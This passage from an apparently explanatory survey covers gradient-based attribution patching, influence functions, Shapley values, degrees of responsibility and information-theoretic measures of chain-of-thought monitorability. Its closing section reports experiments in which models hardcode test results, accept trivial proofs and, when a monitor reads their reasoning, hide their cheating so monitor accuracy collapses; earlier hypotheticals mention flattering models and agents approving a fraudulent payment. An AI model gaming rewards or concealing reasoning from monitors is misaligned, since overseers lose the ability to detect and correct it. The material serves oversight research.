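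For a single component, the integral equals M(a+δ) − M(a), which one patched run would give exactly. Integrated gradients saves computation only if the path changes many components together, and each component's score then depends on how the others change along that path.

### How well the estimates agree with patching

Early results were mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects. For the connections with the largest errors, the effect levelled off on the way from one activation to the other, as in the example that starts from x = 0. Yet over three tasks, the estimates were better overall than an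 automated search based on patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. Finding a circuit only requires the important connections to rank near the top, so the estimated sizes of their effects can be wrong.

Syed and colleagues also point out that KL divergence from the model's normal output doesn't work as the score when gradients are taken at the normal run. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so the normal run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. A tester who used it would wrongly conclude that no component matters.

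Kramár and colleagues looked for components that patching shows to be important but attribution patching misses. They found two common causes. The first is saturation in the attention mechanism. A head spreads its attention over earlier tokens in proportions that add up to 1, and once nearly all of it is on one token, small changes barely affect those proportions. To address this, they recompute the attention exactly for each change and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all the heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

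The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. This requires one backward pass per layer.

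### Screen, flag and fix

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the remaining error to the network downstream of the component, rather than to the component's own curvature, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's curvature produced errors of more than 750%. This probably doesn't conflict with the attention fix, because that fix is for the internal signals that feed directly into the attention calculation, while Zhang and Wang studied neurons and whole heads.

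Their procedure has three steps:

1. Screen: estimate the effect of every component by attribution patching.
2. Flag: calculate a reliability score for each component and flag those above a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix: add the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, to the flagged estimates. If the change is large, split it into several steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one.

The reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate:

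$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 1 means that the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse the estimate's sign. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by patching but only 27th by attribution patching. The head's score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

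The results of the correction depend on the model and the task. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
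| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In the first row, the five-step correction cuts the error by 82%. In the second row, the change in activation is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. The correction hardly helps on facts.

A second-order term isn't always enough. For the saturated function at x = 2, the second derivative is also 0, so the one-step correction adds nothing. With five steps from 2 to 0, the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the estimate is −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

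Flagging also saves less work than it seems to. The score contains the same second-order term that the one-step correction adds, so a tester who has calculated the score has already calculated the correction. Calculating the score takes a forward pass and two backward passes per component, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. A tester who can patch would therefore do better to patch the doubtful components directly.

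Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend ranking the components by their estimates and patching them from the top down. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch components that the estimates missed. To check for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

### When a model breaks the approximation

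A tester can't assume that gradient estimates will work on one model because they worked on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied attribution patching and activation patching to two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured the error in the predicted movement. The two methods' results correlated at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance.

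The worst cases in π0.5 came from reversed directions, where the gradient estimates for four layers were near zero or slightly positive but patching found strongly negative effects. Anyone relying on the gradients would have been wrong about whether those layers made the robot's prediction better or worse. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25.

As a precaution, a tester can patch a sample of components on the model in question and compare the results with the gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such a sample can also improve the estimates for components outside it, because many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. The tester patches a sample that includes components with large and small estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to every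 estimate outside the sample. The tester then uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the whole budget on the largest estimates.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. In factual completion, where the second-order term had helped least, a correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%, though the two methods were tested on different models. The correction required no patching on the new prompts, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that it must be used on a few thousand of them to save more work than it takes to learn. If the earlier prompts aren't representative, the correction can increase the error.

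Even a perfect estimate would have the blind spots of the patching it replaces, such as heads that back each other up.

### Influence functions

Gradients can also replace interventions on training data. Suppose an overseer wants to know which training documents led a model to flatter its users. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one document, training the model again and comparing the results. This takes a full training run per document. Influence functions instead use derivatives to estimate what retraining would show. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

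Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss (the measure of error) over N examples. Removing an example z means reducing its weight in that average by 1/N. To first order, the new parameters are

$$\theta^*_{-z} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

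where L(z, θ*) is the loss on z and H now holds the second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient gives the direction in which the parameters drift once z stops pulling on them, and the inverse of H determines how far. Multiplying the change in the parameters by the gradient of some output, such as the probability of a flattering reply, gives the estimated effect on that output.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how close the formula comes. When θ is fitted to the data 0, 0, 0 and 4 with the loss ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 1. H is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3, so the formula estimates that removing the 4 changes θ by −3/4 = −0.75. The true change is −1, since the mean of the other three numbers is 0.

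The formula underestimates the change because it keeps the curvature fixed, although removing one of four examples reduces the curvature by a quarter. With a million examples, removing one would give an error of one part in a million. The error grows with the share of the data removed, and for half the data the formula would give only half the true change in the mean.

### A different target from retraining

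A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neural networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before it converges. A network's H is also far too large to invert exactly, so researchers approximate it and add a damping term that keeps the parameters near their current values.

Bae and colleagues removed random training images from small image classifiers and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three other calculations. In the first two, they retrained without the image, starting either from the original random parameters or from the trained network. The third, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, also starts from the trained network but raises the loss on the removed image while penalising any change in the network's other predictions or its parameters.

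| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the trained network | With the penalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually have in mind, and argues that the question they do answer is sometimes the better one. If training stopped early, much of what changes on retraining comes from the extra training rather than the missing example. The penalised version of retraining works well for finding mislabelled examples.

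But an overseer who asks whether the model would still flatter users if it had been trained without certain documents is asking about retraining, and a high correlation with the penalised version doesn't answer that. This matters when reading later work, because *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) took the penalised version as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for judging estimates about groups of examples.

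Retraining isn't a fully reliable standard either, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different models, and the difference can easily be larger than the effect of one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the distribution of models that training might produce with and without the example. In a small curve-fitting task, the example that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the distribution. Removing the one that most changed the distribution made the predictions much more erratic but barely moved their average, so the average causal effect would miss the change.

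Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when there is no single best set of parameters. This justifies influence functions better than the original derivation did, but it is still not a guarantee for any particular model.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead removes the randomness from training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. This lets it estimate how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. (Chatzi and colleagues do much the same when they replay a language model's random numbers.) *MAGIC* then differentiates backwards through every training step to get the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of each training example.

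To test the method, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the data. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while predictions from the usual approximations were no better than chance. Influence functions therefore failed on this test because of the approximations, since a straight-line estimate works very well if the derivative is right and the change in the data is small. Accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

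Explaining each output this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the training procedure has to be smooth, which sometimes means modifying it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by differentiating weighted combinations of outputs and reconstructing the individual results from fewer passes. The language model in the paper had only 92 million parameters.

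### Tests on language models

Most work on large models still uses the approximations that need less compute. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across several tasks, and attributed earlier successes to the choice of case studies.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on GPT-2-style models. They removed all the training sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then trained a second model without them. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They ranked the training sentences by comparing each one's influence on the correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect version, and checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

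The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

A low share isn't necessarily an error. The top ten for "The boy hurt himself" included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which may well have helped the model learn the rule. For facts, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. A model that has read "Paris" very often may be more likely to answer "Paris". Sorting sentences by content can't establish whether they changed the answer.

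The facts were also hard to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported well, and the retrained model lost only 261 of them. Presumably it inferred or guessed the others from related text, which is another case of overdetermination, this time among training examples.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) retrained 270 small models as a check, each without a different group of sentences. It warns that influence scores don't predict the size of retraining's effect, and that they may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group has a measurable effect. An overseer can use the scores to shortlist documents, but should then remove those documents together, retrain with several random seeds, and compare the result with removing a random group of the same size. This is realistic for a short fine-tuning run, which may well be where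 a habit like flattery comes from, but rarely for pretraining a large model.

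## Dividing credit among several causes

A yes or no is enough for an overseer who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer, but not for one who has to decide which of many contributors to deal with first. An auditor may have time to investigate only a few of a credit model's forty inputs, and a developer may want to remove the training documents that did most to create a bad habit. If five AI agents jointly approved a fraudulent payment, someone has to decide which to fix. These overseers need comparable numbers, preferably ones that add up to the whole effect. Removing one contributor at a time doesn't provide them, because when either of two contributors would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing and both score zero.

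### What the Shapley axioms settle

The Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over all possible orders of arrival. The main argument for it is a uniqueness theorem. Once someone has chosen a value function v, it is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the shares add up to the value with all contributors minus the value with none.
- Symmetry: two contributors that would add the same amount to every set of others get equal shares.
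- Dummy: a contributor that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each share is the sum of the shares under those two.

The earlier example of the hint and the retrieved passage shows how these conditions determine how the credit is divided. The probability of the hinted answer was 0.4 with neither, 0.6 with the hint alone, 0.7 with the passage alone and 0.8 with both. We can write the rise above 0.4 as the sum of three simpler value functions and divide each one separately.

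| Part of the rise | Hint's share | Passage's share | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 whenever the hint is present | 0.2 | 0 | Dummy |
| 0.3 whenever the passage is present | 0 | 0.3 | Dummy |
| −0.1 when both are present | −0.05 | −0.05 | Symmetry |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.25 | Additivity |

Efficiency ensures that each row adds up to the right amount. The third row is the most debatable. The −0.1 is the overlap between the hint and the passage. Splitting it evenly is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that half of it belongs to each.

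Calculating exact shares requires evaluating every set of contributors, about a million sets for 20 contributors, so testers usually estimate the shares by sampling orders at random. Some variants give up one of the conditions. The Banzhaf index, for example, weights all sets equally instead of all orders, and its values need not add up to the total.

### What it means to leave an input out

The axioms apply to the value function, which for a model is usually its expected output when only the inputs in a set S are known. When inputs are correlated, each input's share of the credit depends on whether one computes that expectation by averaging over cases that match the known inputs or by intervening to set them.

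The two methods differ on the earlier example of a model that outputs X1 and ignores X2, an exact copy of X1. Each input is 1 half the time, and both are 1 in the case considered here.

| | Average over the cases that match the known inputs | Set the known inputs and draw the others at random |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only X1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Only X2 known | 1 | 0.5 |
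| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Share of X1 | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 |
| Share of X2 | ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 | ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the row in which only X2 is known. If we learn that X2 is 1, we can infer that X1 is 1 too, but setting X2 to 1 changes nothing that the model uses.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the second column because only the numbers entered into the program cause its output, and an intervention can change one of them without changing the rest. The first column credits an input that the model doesn't use. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because X2 is a dummy in the model but not in the value function. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley explanations, originally defined its value function by matching cases but approximated it by drawing the absent inputs independently.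 Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is right and that changing it to fit the definition would make it worse.

The first column makes more sense when the question is about information. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a model that predicts death within five years without using body mass index. Averaging over matching cases still gives body mass index some credit, because it correlates with inputs the model uses. An auditor could use the same property to detect that a model which never sees race has access to it through other inputs. Some researchers want such credit and others find it paradoxical, a disagreement that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the "indirect influence" debate.

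Two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* support choosing the method to suit the purpose. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed the features that ranked highest, and their predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventions than when it came from matching cases. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug, and the researchers fitted a model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. The ranking by matching cases recovered more of the 40 genes.

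Averaging over matching cases requires a model of how the inputs relate to each other, while intervening may run the program on combinations that never occur, such as the teenage grandmothers that *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) mentions. That paper also uses a third value function, which sets a feature in a causal model of the world and lets the consequences follow. For example, raising an applicant's income might also reduce their debts. This would suit someone deciding what to do in the world, but it requires the causal model.

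The comparison group affects each input's share of the credit even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a model adds two inputs, each of which is 1 or 2, and both are 2 in this case. If the first input is 2 in 90% of the comparison group and the second in 10%, their shares are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Critics have called this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the shares explain why the output differs from its average, and that the rarer value contributed more to that difference. This seems right, but it means an auditor can change the shares by changing the comparison group.

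Sarpong and Commey therefore propose that anyone who publishes such attributions state the value function and the reference point. They cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Classifiers in which an irrelevant input scores highest

A more basic objection applies even if everyone agrees on how to leave an input out. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, construct a classifier with four independent yes-or-no inputs. It outputs 1 if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and changing the fourth input would not change it. In that case, the fourth input has a Shapley value of 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to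 no minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. They prove that, for every number of inputs from four upwards, there is a classifier for which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. The proof doesn't establish how often training produces such classifiers.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs.

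| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. The average output is 0.75, and it rises to 1 if only the first input is known and to 1.25 if only the second is known. Learning the first input therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is learned first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned second. Its share is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Learning the second input raises the average by 0.5 if it is learned first and doesn't change it if it is learned second, so its share is 0.25.

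One reply is that the two notions of importance simply differ. Shapley values divide the gap between this output and the average, and learning that the second input is 1 does raise the expected output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) responds that an irrelevant input is never necessary for keeping or changing the output, and that no smallest change that alters the output includes one. People who read the shares as importance would investigate the wrong inputs. The arithmetic is correct, but this value function is the wrong choice for finding out what would change this particular decision.

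The critics now blame the value function, v. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the same three researchers keep the Shapley formula and replace v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the old choice of v. The replacements are based on whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. In the simplest version, v is 1 if the set guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The first input in the table then gets all the credit, and the three relevant inputs in the four-input classifier get a third each.

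The drawback is that checking a guarantee means covering every possible value of the other inputs. This is feasible for a small classifier but seems hopeless for a language model, since hardly any part of a prompt would guarantee an answer regardless of the rest.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether a watermark affects the diagnosis from an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these predictions can fail completely with any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's share depends only on its own function.

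Suppose an overseer uses the shares to decide between two ways the model might behave near the current input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip already achieves 1.

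A model with a single input shows why, because completeness makes that input's share equal to the output minus the average output. If income is the only input, an applicant scores 0.7 and the population averages 0.5, then income's share is 0.2. But the score could be rising, falling or flat around the applicant's income, because the model's behaviour at other incomes can always bring the average to 0.5. With more inputs, one can still change the model's behaviour far from the applicant to give the shares any desired values.

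The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, and that the overseer knows nothing else about it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, and their shares do show how they respond to changes. The theorem also describes the worst case, so one might hope that the shares are more informative for trained networks.

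Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, presumably because both tasks concern small changes, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

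They advise defining the task precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In one example, an overseer wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting this with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. Testing one hint in a prompt, though, takes only two sets of runs, so an overseer has little reason to calculate shares instead.

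### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

In the copied-feature example, a model that outputs X1 and one that outputs X2 make identical predictions on all the data. Training might produce either, depending on the random seed. Shares based on interventions would be 0.5 for X1 and 0 for X2 in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. When features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking of them can be faithful (match the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair in order). The proof is only four lines long, and the main assumption is that training can produce good models that rely on the features in opposite orders. A ranking that matches each of these models has to change from one to the next. (Completeness has a different meaning here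 than for Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau's theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and the feature that SHAP ranks first could depend on the random seed about half the time. The lender might then give rejected applicants a different main reason after every retraining. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. In the copied-feature example, the interchangeable features would average 0.25 each, the same result as averaging over matching cases.

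When an overseer is auditing one deployed model, a ranking that changes after retraining isn't an error, because the two models use different inputs. But one model's ranking is weak evidence for conclusions about the data or about lending in general.

### Degrees of responsibility

The definition of actual causality gives only a yes or no, but Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, derive a number from an early version of it. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. If the smallest such number is k, the cause's degree of responsibility is

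$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is a majority vote among 11 people. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. For the Shapley value, let v be 1 for any set with at least the six voters needed to win, and 0 for any smaller set. A voter then raises v from 0 to 1 only by arriving sixth, which happens in 1/11 of all orders, so each voter's Shapley value is 1/11.

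| Vote | Switches before one voter is decisive | Responsibility of each majority voter | Shapley share of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

The Shapley shares always add up to 1, but the degrees of responsibility add up to about 1.8 in the first row and 6 in the last. This is because degrees of responsibility measure how close each voter came to being decisive, and in a 6–5 vote every member of the majority was decisive. Someone dividing a fixed penalty needs the Shapley shares in the last column, while someone who wants to know whose different vote would have prevented the outcome needs the column before it. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), degrees of responsibility roughly match how people assign responsibility.

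The Shapley share again depends on v. If absent voters flip coins instead of counting as votes against, the candidate has an even chance of winning with no voters present, so each share in the 11–0 vote is 1/22. Both measures also shrink as the majority grows. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's responsibility is 1/501. A company could therefore make each of its AI agents look almost blameless by adding agents that vote the same way.

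Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Sometimes it is more appropriate to base blame on what a person should have known than on what they did know. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so their definition doesn't settle moral blame.

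### Blame among agents

An overseer could use the same measures for a team of AI agents. If several agents vote on a payment, the voting example applies directly. To compute Shapley shares, the overseer would have to decide what it means for an agent to be absent. Removing the agent could give different shares from replacing it with a standard model. Five agents form 32 possible teams, and the overseer would have to run each team many times if the agents act with some randomness.

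Agents often work in sequence, though, and pass on earlier agents' mistakes as well as their own. Janzing and colleagues address this problem with intrinsic causal contributions. In one of their examples, three authors write a document, each adding a section and passing it on. Intervening on the last author's output could change all three sections, so the last author has the most influence by that measure. The intrinsic contribution covers only what each author added. To calculate it, one writes the final result as a function of the independent noise that enters at each step, measures how much knowing each noise term reduces uncertainty about the result, and averages over the possible orders of the terms, as Shapley did.

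Suppose the first agent in a chain of three introduces a wrong figure and the other two copy it. The first agent has all of the intrinsic contribution and the others have none. Intrinsic contribution is the right measure for finding where the error came from, but an overseer who wants to know which agents could have caught it should use interventions. The result also depends on complete records, because if the logs start with the second agent, that agent appears to be the source.

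### Data valuation

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed data Shapley, in which the contributors are training examples and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. An overseer can replace performance with another measure, such as how often the model flatters its users.

Suppose two identical documents each teach a model to flatter users, and the rate of flattery is 10% without them and 30% with either or both. Leave-one-out retraining gives each document zero credit. Data Shapley gives each 10 percentage points, half of the 20-point rise.

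Computing exact Shapley values would require training a model on every subset of the data, and even an approximation takes many training runs. The average also includes models trained on very little data, which may have little in common with the deployed one. If a developer pays for data by its Shapley value, sellers can earn more by submitting duplicates. If the two documents come from different sellers and one seller submits a second copy, each of the three copies is worth 6.7 points, and that seller's total rises from 10 to 13.3.

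### Quantitative input influence

Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick developed quantitative input influence in 2016 to audit automated decisions about people. The auditor chooses a quantity of interest, such as one person's outcome or the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The auditor then replaces an input with random draws from the population, keeps the other inputs fixed, and measures how much the quantity changes. Because an input may matter only in combination with others, the method also randomises sets of inputs and can use the Shapley value to average each input's effect over those sets. Janzing and colleagues say this work already contained, at least implicitly, the ideas behind their case for interventions.

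In an audit for discrimination, the auditor can use the method to learn which input is responsible for a gap between groups, as well as that the gap exists. In the copied-feature example, let X2 be a person's group, and let the model ignore X2 and accept everyone for whom X1 is 1. One group then has an acceptance rate of 100% and the other 0%. Randomising X1 removes the gap, while randomising the model's X2 input changes nothing, so X1 has all the influence on the gap.

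## Judging whether written reasoning informs a monitor

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought tries to predict whether the model is doing something its overseers would object to. Any association the monitor can read helps with that, causal or not. This makes its job easier than that of an auditor who wants to close a gap between two groups and has to find the cause. In the résumé-screening example, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" hardly affected the decision, but a monitor would have learned the decision by reading it. Mutual information suits this task because it counts every such association, though that is a weakness when the question is whether a hint changed an answer.

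Training can make reasoning more useful to a monitor without making the answer depend more on it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on maths, code, science and instruction-following. Monitors usually became better at detecting the influence of hints, mostly in the first 300 training steps. The improvement was associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with stronger causal reliance on the reasoning.

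### The most that reasoning can add

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses four variables: the prompt X, the written reasoning Z, the output O, and Y, the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model generates the reasoning from the prompt, then the output from both. Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the framework doesn't cover properties of the process that produces the output, such as whether the model realises it is being tested.

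Let δ be the gain in accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, for a monitor that makes the best possible use of both. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)},$$

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning once the prompt is known. It is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). To see where the bound comes from, note that the best monitor guesses whichever value of Y is most probable. Reading Z helps only by shifting those probabilities, so the gain can't exceed the size of the shift. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that size to the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average divergence is I(Y;Z|X).

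The bound is loose. Suppose half of all programs cheat. If the reasoning raises the monitor's accuracy from 50% to 55%, it carries about 0.005 nats of information about Y, and the bound is 10 percentage points, twice the actual gain. If the reasoning always reveals whether a program cheats, the gain is 50 points and the bound is 118 points, which is too high to be useful. The bound is most informative when it is zero, because reasoning that carries no information about Y can't help any monitor.

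Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. When half of the programs cheat, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.12 bits, 90% takes 0.53 and 99% takes 0.92.

However, information doesn't always improve accuracy, which makes accuracy a poor measure for rare misbehaviour. Suppose 1% of programs cheat, and an evasive-sounding chain of thought raises the probability to 30%. The best guess is still that the program is honest, so accuracy stays the same, even though most overseers would want to look at that program.

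### Informative about the wrong thing

Estimating I(Y;Z|X) requires someone to label outputs for the property in question. It is easier to estimate I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning gives about the output as a whole. The two are related by

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + R,$$

where the remainder R is whatever the reasoning reveals about the output beyond the property. None of the terms can be negative, so a monitor can gain from the reasoning only if I(O;Z|X) is positive. But a positive value may come entirely from R.

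Suppose a coding model writes half of its programs in Python and half in C, and cheats on the tests half the time regardless of language. If its reasoning discusses only which language to use, it gives 1 bit of information about the output and none about cheating. The monitor is then right about cheating 50% of the time, as it would be with the prompt alone. If the reasoning instead revealed only whether the program cheats, I(O;Z|X) would again be at least 1 bit, but the monitor would always be right.

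Real monitors also perform worse than the ideal one. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to an information gap, where the monitor wrongly predicts the output the reasoning will lead to, and an elicitation error, where it would misjudge the property even when given the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, but an overseer who distrusts the model may not want to rely on its judgment.

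### Rewarding informative reasoning

Since I(O;Z|X) needs no labels, a developer can use it as a training reward. Anwar and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt, each with its own reasoning $z_k$ and output. For response i, the estimate is

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i,x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k,x),$$

where π is the model's own probability. This compares how probable the output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all 16 chains of thought. If the probability is 0.9 after half of them, including its own, and 0.1 after the other half, the estimate is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. They divide the estimate by the length of the output, rescale it and cap it. If every chain of thought makes the output equally probable, the estimate is zero, however openly the model explains itself.

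They tested the reward on models with about 7 billion parameters, in three tasks with a built-in loophole:

- In the coding task, the model sees two of a program's three tests and earns the reward for passing those two, so it can write the expected results into the program.
- In the maths task, the questions are hard and any negative number counts as correct.
- In the formalisation task, the model translates theorems into the language of the proof checker Lean. Any statement that compiles earns the reward, including a trivial one unrelated to the theorem.

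Some of the models also earned a reward when a monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning judged that they weren't cheating. A model that cheated could therefore earn more reward by hiding it. The table shows monitor accuracy, followed by the share of responses that cheated, at the end of training.

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92%, 96% | 32%, 99% | 16%, 85% |
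| Task and monitor | 28%, 72% | 6%, 97% | 1%, 98% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 89%, 12% | 94%, 1% | 51%, 26% |

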